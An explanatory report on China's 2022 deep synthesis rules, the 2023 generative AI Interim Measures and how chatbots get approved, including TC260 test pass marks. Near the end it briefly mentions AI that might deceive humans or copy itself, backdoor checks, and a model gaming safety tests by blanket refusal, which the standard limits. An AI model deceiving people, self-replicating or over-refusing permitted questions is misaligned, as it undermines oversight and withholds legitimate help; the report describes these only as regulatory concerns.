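# Tom Nunlist on China's deep synthesis and generative AI rules

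## Who is Tom Nunlist, and what did China's 2022 deep synthesis rules require?

Tom Nunlist is an analyst of Chinese technology and data policy who has worked for several years at Trivium China, a Beijing-based consultancy that briefs companies, investors and governments on Chinese regulation. He was there while China wrote its first binding rules on AI-generated content: the deep synthesis provisions of 2022, which cover deepfakes and other synthetic media, and the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover chatbots and other generative AI services. According to his biography in *Cross-border data laws* (2025), an interview published by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, he specializes in data security and governance and has consulted for Fortune 100 clients on matters from risk assessment to government relations. Trivium China's *Flash Talk* (2023) lists him as a senior analyst in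 April 2023, and a company listing from that August lists him as associate director, a title he still held in March 2025. Kendra Schaefer, who appears with him in the firm's video talks, is the partner who leads its technology policy research, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Kendra Schaefer* profile.

Most of Nunlist's public commentary concerns data. In December 2021 he appeared on TechNode's podcast *China Tech Investor* (2021) to discuss the three pieces of legislation that shape Chinese data policy. In the CKGSB interview he was fairly critical of the rules on sending data abroad, saying that early enforcement "didn't really work for either businesses or regulators". The government withdrew the least tenable parts in March 2024, in his view largely because businesses had complained. His public commentary on AI-generated content is much thinner and consists mainly of short notices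 for video talks, including one from April 2023 on the draft generative AI rules. Trivium China offers a free daily email on Chinese policy but charges for its daily technology note, and much of Nunlist's analysis is available only to subscribers. Public sources therefore often show which subjects he addressed but not what he concluded. No public source credits him with a comment on the deep synthesis provisions, though this doesn't show that he had no view on them.

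### The regulator and its earlier rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the work on both sets of rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that all of the CAC's early rules on algorithms shared a concern about how people create and spread content online. Face-swap videos had caught the Chinese public's attention, and officials began to consider what deepfakes could do. Technology companies nudged regulators away from the word "deepfakes" and towards "deep synthesis", a blander and much broader term. The CAC published a draft in its own name on 28 January 2022, and Creemers (2022), in *Translation*, put it into English within days. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security joined the CAC in signing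 the final text that November.

The three bodies signed a departmental rule, which ranks below a law. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, and its standing committee pass laws. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies such as the CAC write departmental rules to put both into practice. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), reflects this lower rank. Article 1 bases the rule on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and an administrative regulation on internet services. Under Article 2, any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence. Article 22 sets no fines of its own and refers violations to the penalties in existing laws and administrative regulations, with police penalties and criminal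 prosecution for more serious cases.

The provisions are binding despite their lower rank, which also lets the regulator issue them without a vote in the legislature. A CAC office meeting adopted them on 3 November 2022, the three heads signed them on 25 November, and they took effect on 10 January 2023, less than a year after the draft.

The CAC had already used the same instrument for recommendation algorithms, which decide what users see in news feeds, shops and video apps, in rules that took effect on 1 March 2022. Sheehan traces those rules to official alarm over Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of editors to choose stories, which weakened the Communist Party's control over what people read. The rules ban unreasonable price discrimination and the synthetic generation of fake news, protect workers whose shifts are set by an algorithm, and let users turn recommendations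 off. 段, 徐 and 王 (2022), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out in *虚拟数字人系列之六* that these rules and two earlier ones on online content already touched on generated material in general terms, and that the deep synthesis draft spelled out the uses and duties.

The recommendation rules also created algorithm filing, their most lasting contribution to the control of AI-generated content. A company whose algorithm has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must register basic information about it with the CAC and assess its security. The phrase refers to a service that could shape what many people think or move them to act together. The deep synthesis provisions use this loose test in Articles 19 and 20, but they do not include it in the definitions in Article 23 or set a threshold for the number of users or posts. A developer therefore has to look to other state rules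 and the regulator's practice to learn whether a product is covered.

### The duties, applied to a voice-cloning app

The provisions have 25 articles and place most duties on the "deep synthesis service provider", the organisation or person that offers the service. "Technical supporters", the firms that supply the underlying technology, have lighter duties.

An app might let a user record a short sample of speech, type a script and receive an audio clip of the script in the recorded voice. The user could keep the clip or post it to a public feed in the app. Such a product was realistic when the rules took effect. That week, Mollman (2023) reported in *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled* on VALL-E, a Microsoft research model that could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample.

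Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile phone number, an identity card number or the national online identity service. It explicitly bans providers only from offering *publication* services to unverified users, so the app may not let an unverified user post to the feed. It is less clear whether the app could let that user make a private clip, though the safe course for the developer is to verify everyone at registration.

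Article 10 requires the provider to check both what users put in and what comes out, by software or by hand, so the developer must screen the typed script as well as the finished audio. The developer must also maintain a library of features for recognising illegal and harmful material, and keep logs. Suppose a user types a mock news bulletin announcing that a bank has stopped withdrawals. Article 6 forbids both providers and users to make or spread fake news with deep synthesis. When the developer finds the clip, it must deal with it, keep a record, report it and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. Article 11 also requires the developer to refute the rumour, and Article 12 requires a channel for complaints and appeals. Content review is probably the most expensive part of the provisions for a small company, because the work grows with every clip.

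The report under Article 10 goes to the cyberspace authorities, meaning the CAC and its local offices, and to other competent departments. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which reproduces a version by China Law Translate, and the unofficial translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China* both have "telecommunications department", a different body, in place of the cyberspace authorities.

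Article 14 of the provisions covers any function that edits faces, voices or other biometric information. It requires the provider to prompt users to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent, which in Chinese data law means consent to the specific use rather than a blanket agreement. Caixin's *China to Set Rules for Creating 'Deepfakes'* (2022) likewise described the duty as telling users that they need permission in advance. If a user uploads a recording of their manager to clone the voice, the developer meets this part of Article 14 by displaying the reminder, and nothing in the article obliges it to check that the manager agreed. Microsoft's researchers had proposed a stronger safeguard for VALL-E, a protocol to ensure that the speaker approves the use of their voice.

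Under a separate paragraph of the same article, if the developer uses the recordings to train its model, it must keep them secure and follow the rules on personal information, whatever its users have promised.

A person whose voice someone has copied can also go to court, and the law on this has since changed. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on civil disputes that involve AI. According to *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test* (Bhatia, 2026), an article on a deepfake detection vendor's website, making a recognisable digital replica of a real person without consent now infringes that person's personality rights. The manager's claim would then depend on whether listeners could recognise the voice, and a reminder on the upload screen would not settle it.

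The rules require two kinds of label. Article 16 requires a technical mark on everything that users generate or edit with the service, in a form that does not interfere with use. Sheehan reads this as a digital watermark, which for an audio clip would presumably be a signal that software can detect but a listener cannot hear. He notes that a 2023 technical standard clarified the watermarking requirements. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the content might confuse or mislead the public, and the services it lists include those that synthesise or imitate voices. This label must be in a "reasonable position", which is easier to interpret for a picture than for a sound file. The developer might add a spoken notice at the start of the clip or a caption beside it in the feed, and the provisions do not specify which. For services not listed in Article 17, the provider need only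 offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone, including users, from removing, altering or hiding either kind of mark.

Since September 2025, separate measures on labelling AI-generated content have applied alongside Articles 16 and 17. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, lists these measures beside the deep synthesis provisions. They added to the older duties without repealing them. Duan (2026), a partner at Han Kun, records the deep synthesis provisions as still in force in February 2026.

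Whether the developer must file depends on the public opinion test. The public feed makes it hard for the developer to argue that the app has little power to sway or mobilise anyone, as it could if the app only returned each clip to the person who ordered it. Under Article 19, a provider that meets the test must follow the filing procedure in the recommendation-algorithm rules, update its entry when details change, and cancel it when the service ends. After filing, the developer must display its filing number prominently in the app, with a link to the public record. The Digital Policy Alert translation keeps the reference to the earlier rules, but the AGORA text drops it and so doesn't show that the CAC was extending a register it already ran.

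A security assessment, by contrast, is required with or without the feed. Article 15 requires one from anyone who provides models, templates or similar tools that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, or objects or scenes that might involve national security or the national image. The provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire a professional body. Article 20 also requires an assessment for new products and functions that meet the public opinion test. A developer that launched the app as a private tool and added the feed a year later would therefore need a new assessment then.

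If the developer licenses its speech model from another company, that company is a technical supporter. It shares the duties on training data, the consent reminder and the assessment of biometric tools, and it must also follow the filing procedure under Article 19. The developer, which deals with the public, remains responsible for identity checks, content review and labels.

Article 13 makes app stores help enforce the rules. They must check whether a deep synthesis app has its assessment and filing in order, and refuse, suspend or remove it if it breaks the rules. For a small developer, a store's refusal may well matter more than a visit from the regulator. Where officials find a serious information security risk, Article 21 allows them to order the provider to suspend information updates, new user registrations or other services until it has fixed the problem.

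### Text generators in the definition

The provisions cover more than deepfakes, although much of the coverage outside China treated them as a deepfake law and most of the duties above do seem aimed at forged faces and voices. Article 23 defines deep synthesis as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Its list of examples begins with generating passages of text, converting writing style, and question-and-answer dialogue. Article 17 likewise lists "intelligent dialogue" and "intelligent writing" first among the services that need a conspicuous label. *China's deepfake regulation takes effect Jan. 10*, in which the privacy professionals' association IAPP summarized a Wall Street Journal report, did mention text-generation software alongside image and audio tools.

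ChatGPT cannot have been the reason the rules covered text. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, five days after the three Chinese agencies had signed the provisions, and the draft definition that the Han Kun lawyers set out in August already included text. When Chinese companies released similar services in 2023, rules on real names, content review, labels and filing were already in place.

The CAC applied the provisions in that way in early September 2023, when it released its second list of deep synthesis algorithms. The list had 110 entries, including Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot. Trivium China's note *Governing the ungovernable* (2023) treated the list as an early move in a long process: "A governance journey of 1,000 miles begins with a single step." The note is unsigned, so this view can be credited to the firm but not to Nunlist. The note calls the entries licences, a stronger term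 than "filing", which Article 19 uses. A filing is formally a registration rather than a permission, but a company that cannot get into an app store without one may see little difference.

Graham Webster, who ran Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese digital policy, argued as the rules took effect that other countries could learn from this early attempt despite the difference in political systems. According to Mollman, Webster reasoned that outsiders would be able to watch how the rules worked in practice and how they affected businesses. The provisions regulate at length what a system produces and who may use it, but they have only one short paragraph on training data, a major issue for developers of language models. That paragraph, in Article 14, covers data security and respect for personal information, with no requirement that the data be accurate or free of copyright claims.

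## Why did the April 2023 draft cause alarm, and what had changed by July?

On 11 April 2023, three months after the deep synthesis provisions took effect, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI services and invited comments until 10 May. ChatGPT had been out for less than five months, and Chinese companies were hurrying to build rivals. Nunlist and Schaefer discussed the draft on 14 April in a video talk for subscribers, Trivium China's *CAC’s draft “ChatGPT” regs could blow up AIGC* (2023), whose title uses the industry's abbreviation for AI-generated content. The public notice for the talk presents the "broad, vague" restrictions on training data as the draft's bombshell. This notice is the closest thing to a statement by Nunlist on the April draft in any publicly available source, but it is thin evidence of his views. It is unsigned and advertises a conversation between two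 people, so it doesn't show which of them held which view. The word "could" in the title also doesn't show how likely they thought the damage was.

### A guarantee that no developer could give

The restrictions are in Article 7 of the draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues translated for Stanford's DigiChina project as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 7 made providers responsible for the lawfulness of the data used in pre-training, in which a model learns language from a mass of text, and in the later training that adjusts its behaviour. The data could not infringe intellectual property, and including personal information required the person's consent or another legal ground. Providers also had to be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

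A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a passage. To become fluent, it needs an enormous amount of text, most of which developers copy from the web. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would read about 30 million words a year. At that rate, 10,000 people would need a year to read a training set of 300 billion words, which was not large by the standards of 2023. Software can discard pages that come from banned sites or contain banned words, but it cannot reliably determine whether a page's account of a battle or a bankruptcy is true. A developer could meet a duty to take care over its training data, but not a duty to guarantee that all of it was true, because a single false page would put the developer in breach.

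Schaefer made this argument at length in *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, a China Project podcast recorded in late April. She called the accuracy requirement "the kicker". In her simplified account, OpenAI had trained its model on the internet, and the draft made that method impossible for a Chinese company. She also doubted that Chinese law defined "authentic", "accurate" or "objective", and Daum agreed that it did not. She expected companies to retreat to narrow business uses in the short to medium term. For instance, a carmaker could train a model on its own customer data for one purpose that a regulator could inspect.

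The podcast's host, Kaiser Kuo, objected that OpenAI had cleaned up its chatbot within months using human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to prefer the better ones. He said Chinese developers could surely do the same with stricter limits. Schaefer replied that this depended on whether regulators would let companies make mistakes in public while they fixed the problems. Human feedback also corrects only what a model produces, while Article 7 governed the data used to train it. Even a perfectly behaved chatbot would have broken the rule if its developer had trained it on the open web.

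Daum, a legal scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center who had made his own translation of the draft, thought its problems went beyond accuracy. He gave the example of an old painting of a unicorn, which can be copied accurately even though unicorns don't exist. He found the copyright clause circular because it banned data that infringed copyright without settling whether training on a protected work is infringement. He also asked whether the clause on personal information would require consent from someone in the background of a street photograph.

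But Daum was calmer than Schaefer about the consequences. He thought Chinese officials enforced content rules mainly against material that caused a disturbance, so he expected AI-generated content to keep circulating on Chinese social media, with some chilling effect on harmless speech. He called the draft a "band aid" for an immediate problem and thought outsiders should pay as much attention to China's long-term plans for computing power and data markets. Schaefer reminded listeners that the text was only a draft. She predicted that companies would complain to the CAC and that readers would be able to infer their complaints by comparing the draft with the later version.

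### How much of the draft was new

Specialists in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future*, a forum from the same month, disagreed about how far the draft departed from existing rules. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and then a member of OpenAI's board, held a similar view to Trivium's on training data. She thought Chinese groups would most likely struggle to assemble data sets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors, but allowed that the rule might give them an advantage by pushing them to build better filters. She also worried about Article 5, which made a company that offered its model through a programming interface responsible for everything the model generated, even when the fault lay in a customer's app.

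Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, raised a similar objection to Article 4, which required generated content to be "true and accurate". Models learn patterns in text and have no separate way to check what is true. The draft also left open whether an incomplete answer would count as a false one.

Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, by contrast, called the draft "unsurprising" in a way. Since 2014, the CAC had issued similar rules for every kind of online content, with similar lists of banned material and the same liability for large services. He expected Chinese chatbots to develop in cars and household goods, where users rarely ask about politics. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations also saw nothing new in the draft's approach to censorship, although he thought compliance would take more staff or specialised software. Zac Haluza, one of the draft's translators, was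 the most optimistic. He thought developers might turn to industrial and administrative tools as a safe option, which could benefit China's weak market for business software.

Sheehan found the draft "partly duplicative" because its definition of generative AI nearly repeated the definition of deep synthesis, replacing "virtual scenes" with "code". He attributed the repetition to the CAC having a different technology in mind each time. The earlier rules targeted deepfakes, while the draft demanded true and accurate output, which makes sense for a chatbot but not for an image generator.

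Some analysts also doubted that the rules could be fully enforced. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expected them to serve at first mainly as a deterrent, since the censors' keyword methods would not work on a system that composes a new answer to every question. Caroline Meinhardt, another DigiChina contributor, was unsure how strictly officials could apply the data rules but pointed out that even vague rules would give them a way to shut a service down.

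The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Creemers and Huang were writing mostly about censorship and liability, where the draft did follow older rules. Trivium's notice focused on the demands on training data, which had little precedent in those rules. These demands were the newest part of the draft and the hardest for a developer to meet by hiring more moderators.

### What the final text changed

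The CAC and six other agencies signed the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which reproduces an unofficial English translation.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China only; exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public (Art. 2) |
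| Training data | Provider must be able to "ensure" truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Provider must take "effective measures" to increase them (Art. 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability, according to the type of service (Art. 4) |
| Retraining after banned output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct it by retraining or similar means, and report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
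| Real-name registration | Required (Art. 9) | No clause of its own; provider signs a service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service to the public (Art. 6) | Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity (Art. 17) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no higher law covers (Art. 20) | No fine of its own; refers to higher laws, and allows suspension (Art. 21) |
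| Issuing agencies | CAC alone | CAC and six others |
| Promotion of the industry | One general article (Art. 3) | Equal weight for development and security; support for shared computing, public data and new uses (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

A change of a few words to the training-data clause removed the impossible guarantee. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, Sun and Zeng describe a shift from a duty to achieve an outcome to a duty of conduct. A developer that filters its data sensibly can now comply even if false pages remain. The clauses on output moved in the same direction, but the copyright clause changed less. Providers must not infringe rights that others lawfully hold, which still leaves Daum's question unanswered. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024)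 observes that the measures leave the meaning of infringement to later courts or legislation.

Toner had wondered why the draft seemed to cover laboratory research. The Chinese sentence is less clear on this than the English, since it can be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. Under the final text, a university can experiment with a model, and a bank can run one for its own staff, without coming under the measures. Zhang considers this exemption extremely important, and Sun and Zeng note that neither the deep synthesis provisions nor the rules on recommendation algorithms have a similar one. The exemption applies only while the public has no access. If the bank opened its model to customers, it would become a provider and would presumably also be responsible for the data behind the model.

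The three-month deadline would have been expensive to meet. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) points out that companies would have had to retrain models outside their normal development cycles and keep correcting old ones, which would have been especially hard on open-source developers, who release their models for others to use. Under the final text, retraining is one of several remedies. But the provider must act promptly and must also report illegal content to the authorities, a reporting duty that was not in Article 15 of the draft.

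Some of the other concessions are smaller than they appear. The July version dropped the real-name clause, but the deep synthesis provisions impose the same duty, and the law firm Latham & Watkins still lists it among the obligations of AI services in 2026. The July version also dropped the fine of at most 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars), but that was a small sum for a company of Baidu's size, and both versions refer first to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and the data laws. Regulators could still suspend a service, which would do real harm. The narrower test for security assessments helps a start-up whose tool has little to do with public debate, but a chatbot that answers the general public on any subject would probably still fall under it.

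Users lost some protection in the revision. The draft banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed, but the final text dropped the ban. Providers' duty to guard against excessive reliance or addiction, which had covered all users, now covers only minors.

### What stayed strict

The final text did not significantly loosen control over content. Generated content must still uphold core socialist values, and Article 4 now also bans content that harms the nation's image. The article applies to users as well as providers. Providers are still responsible as producers of the content, and the definition of a provider still includes those that work through a programming interface, so Toner's objection still applies. Service agreements may divide responsibility between a provider and its users, but Sun and Zeng do not think a provider can use them to shift all of its liability.

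The July rules also kept the duties to obtain consent for personal information and to label images and video. They extended the requirement of lawful sources to the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a provider builds its service. The new Article 20 has the CAC ask other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking them.

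Inspections may have become more intrusive. The draft required providers to describe their data and algorithms on request. Sun and Zeng read Article 19 of the final text as requiring providers to hand over the actual training data and algorithms. The article is worded more loosely. It requires providers to explain these things and give "necessary" technical and data support, so much depends on what an inspector considers necessary. It also requires inspectors to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

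Trivium China returned to the subject on 26 July 2023, in the first of a new series of fortnightly videos. The public notice lists regulations on AI-generated content among several topics, including export controls on critical minerals. It credits the episode to the firm's technology team without naming a speaker, and contains no assessment of the final rules. The notice for the second episode, on 8 August, names Nunlist, but that episode dealt with parental controls on apps and devices. There is therefore no public basis for saying whether he thought the July text had removed the danger.

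### Why the CAC gave ground

Schaefer's prediction about complaints held up well, since the clauses on data, accuracy and retraining all changed in ways that developers had reason to want. Sun and Zeng attribute several amendments to feedback from industry and legal experts, and they name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies, along with research institutes tied to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times for *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) that some influential technology companies have succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage. In an earlier case, according to Zhang, the legislature scrapped most of the eight detailed data provisions in the first draft of China's E-Commerce Law after intensive lobbying.

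However, none of these accounts links a specific amendment to a company's submission, and the flaw in Article 7 was obvious enough that officials could have corrected it without much prompting. The New York Times also makes the retreat look larger than it was. It reports that the draft required training data to reflect core socialist values, which would have set Chinese companies back by months. In fact, Article 4 of the draft applied those values to generated content, and Article 7 did not mention them. The estimate of months is still useful because it suggests a more modest threat than the title of Trivium's talk does.

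Lobbying explains the new promotional articles less well. Zhang regards the final text as a compromise in which the parts of government that favoured AI development prevailed over those that wanted tight control. The list of signatories gives this view some support, because it includes the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which The China Project's article saw as a potential counterweight to the CAC. Other agencies had also signed the final versions of the CAC's two earlier sets of rules, but Sheehan's lists of those signatories include neither the planning agency nor the science ministry. Article 6's support for shared computing and public data is also much closer to their work than to an internet censor's.

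Economic conditions strengthened these ministries' case. Growth was weak in 2023, and Zhang estimates that the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 had cost China's technology companies more than a trillion dollars in market value. American controls on advanced chips gave Beijing another reason not to burden its developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the measures in a "Catch-Up Era" from 2022 to early 2025, when the government loosened restrictions to revive growth. These pressures explain the overall direction of the changes better than they explain any single clause.

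The CAC's own habits probably mattered too. Schaefer said in the podcast that Chinese regulators like to "fail fast and often" because in a one-party system they can publish an unfinished rule and revise it later without a long political fight. On this view, a severe draft carries little risk for the CAC and doesn't necessarily mean it ever intended to enforce every clause as written. It did something similar in December 2025, when it issued a draft on human-like AI companions that again set demanding terms for training data, this time explicitly tied to core socialist values. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, cited the 2023 precedent and predicted that the clause would soften. The CAC and four other authorities adopted the final rules on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate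 Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reported that the planning agency was again among them.

According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the final measures internally on 23 May 2023, only thirteen days after the comment period closed, but the agencies did not sign them until seven weeks later. If the main concessions were already in the May text, the CAC had probably expected to make them, but if they were added in June, the other ministries are the more likely source.

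## What must a developer do to get a chatbot approved?

Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a Chinese company that wants to offer its own language model to the public as a chatbot must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and complete the algorithm filing introduced by the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The article includes no test by officials and no requirement to wait for approval before launch. In practice, the company must also complete a separate model filing through the CAC's provincial office, and officials put questions to the model before they accept it.

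The most detailed account of this procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study of the registry published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, read official documents and legal commentary, and between April and June 2024 interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The sources sometimes contradicted each other, and the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience may differ from another's.

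### From the finished model to the filing

The developer first has to establish whether its product meets the public opinion test in Article 17. A general chatbot almost certainly does. It is less clear whether a tool sold to businesses does, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret the scope fairly broadly and may include some of these products.

A company that builds its app on another firm's model has an easier route. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China register apps that directly call a model that has already completed its filing, according to the agency's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026). The company in this example trained its own model, so it needs the full model filing.

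A developer would typically start with the algorithm filing. The rules require basic information, such as the name and type of the algorithm and a self-assessment report. Sheehan found more questions in the CAC's user manual, including whether the input data contains biometric or identity information and which open-source and self-built datasets the company used. Bit Wise's sources described this filing as relatively easy and largely a formality. The 2022 rules allow a company to file up to ten working days after its service starts. One model may need two entries. Baidu filed Ernie as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for its business products.

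Lawyers describe the division between the two filings slightly differently. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a product that combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms. They say the generative model needs the model filing and only the search and ranking algorithms need the algorithm filing. But they also write that companies must file generative algorithms with the central CAC, which fits Bit Wise's account better. It is safer for the company to complete both filings for its model.

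For the model filing, the company sends the provincial CAC office a security self-assessment report, its service agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The security assessment in Article 17 has in effect become part of this filing, which the article does not mention. Industry insiders said in 2024 that practically every developer carried out the assessment itself instead of hiring an outside agency.

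### The content that a chatbot must not generate

The Communist Party's twelve core socialist values range from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendliness. Nobody tests a chatbot for friendliness. Article 4 of the Interim Measures, in AGORA's text, puts the duty to uphold these values in the same clause as a list of prohibited content, and for a developer the list is what matters. It bans content that:

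- incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system;
- endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image;
- incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability;
- advocates terrorism or extremism;
- promotes ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
- promotes violence or obscenity;
- spreads fake and harmful information.

The rest of the article requires measures against discrimination on grounds such as faith, sex, age or health. It also protects intellectual property, trade secrets, and people's reputation, privacy and wellbeing, and calls for more accurate and reliable output.

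TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turned these clauses into a checklist of 31 risks, in five groups that follow the order of Article 4. The first group covers violations of core socialist values. Its eight risks are roughly the seven bans above, plus anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The next three groups cover nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations and seven violations of other people's rights. The last group has two risks, grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, which apply only to sensitive services such as medical information or psychological counselling.

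A reviewer can apply some of these categories fairly easily. Others, such as harm to the nation's image, depend on what officials find objectionable at the time, and the checklist does not define them further.

### The tests and their pass marks

At first, companies and officials worked out informally whether a model was safe enough to release, according to Sheehan. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), released that February, gave them figures to work with. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard with a higher status, has been in force since 1 November 2025. Some of the companies that have to pass its tests helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The table gives the main figures in the 2025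 standard.

| Item | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, with 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination | Update at least weekly |
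| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 in the bank, 1,000 in the sample | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 in the sample | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank, 300 in the sample | At most 5% refused |

A "source" can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. If 6% of the posts on a forum contain banned material, the company must leave out the whole forum. It must then filter the data it does collect. These tests mainly measure unlawful content, and only one of the risks that count against a source, "false and harmful information", concerns accuracy. The April draft had alarmed Schaefer by demanding a guarantee that training data was true, but the tests set no separate pass mark for this.

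Suppose a company tests its model's answers by drawing 1,000 questions at random from its bank, and its reviewers find that 930 of the answers contain none of the 31 risks. The model scores 93% and passes the human review. The company also has to check the answers with software, such as a keyword filter or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). If the software finds 890 of 1,000 answers acceptable, the model scores 89% and fails, even though it passed the human review.

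A model could do well on this test by refusing every awkward question, so the standard also limits refusals. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 15 of another 300 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. A developer therefore can't simply block politics, because the model has to discuss the Chinese political system when a question is acceptable and recognise when it is not.

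The 90% mark is less strict on politics than it looks. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 out of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model that gave banned answers to half of those and made no other mistakes would still score about 90%. The refusal test would probably catch such a model, but the company writes the questions and marks the answers in both tests. Bit Wise also points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the May 2024 draft of the standard, that the tests do not require red teaming (deliberate attempts to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer).

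### What changed between the versions

The main figures have hardly changed. Sheehan reported the same limits for training data and answers in TC260's first draft, from October 2023, and Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* found the sizes of the keyword list and question banks unchanged in February 2024. The 2025 standard does require some companies to check more training data by hand, sampling 4,000 items from each type of data instead of 4,000 in total.

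The 2025 standard dropped several of the other requirements. One, in the 2024 document, allowed a provider to build its service on another firm's foundation model only if that model had completed a filing. Geopolitechs warned that strict enforcement would hurt Chinese start-ups that were using Llama 2, an American model. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that a company could still get approved if it retrained a foreign model enough. Yin and colleagues write that without this rule, the CAC still tends to be more cautious when it reviews products that rely on foreign services.

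The 2024 document also advised providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This advice came with no test, and the 2025 standard omits it. The 2025 standard also drops an assessment of the chip supply chain and the rule that people in three senior roles must sign an in-house report. Under the 2024 document, a provider had to act, for instance by suspending the service, against a user who entered banned material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set and publish their own limit. The 2025 standard adds a requirement to check models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and new rules for models that run on a user's own device.

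Neither text is legally binding. The 2025 version is a "recommended" standard, and most of its figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", although the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark are in the main text. Geopolitechs explains that companies follow such documents anyway because some Chinese technology standards set out what a regulator wants to see, while others only promote good practice, and the 2024 document was the only official text with any detail on how to pass the assessment.

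### The regulator's own questions

Good scores in these tests do not guarantee approval. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised clients that provincial CAC offices often want more than the standard requires. It recommended at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial interest in making the process sound demanding, but Bit Wise's interviews also suggest that officials do not simply accept a company's own results.

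The company has to create test accounts so that the provincial office can use the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies. Sources disagreed about whether the provincial offices test models themselves or only forward documents to Beijing, and Bit Wise suggests that this may vary by province. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and resubmits it, sometimes several times.

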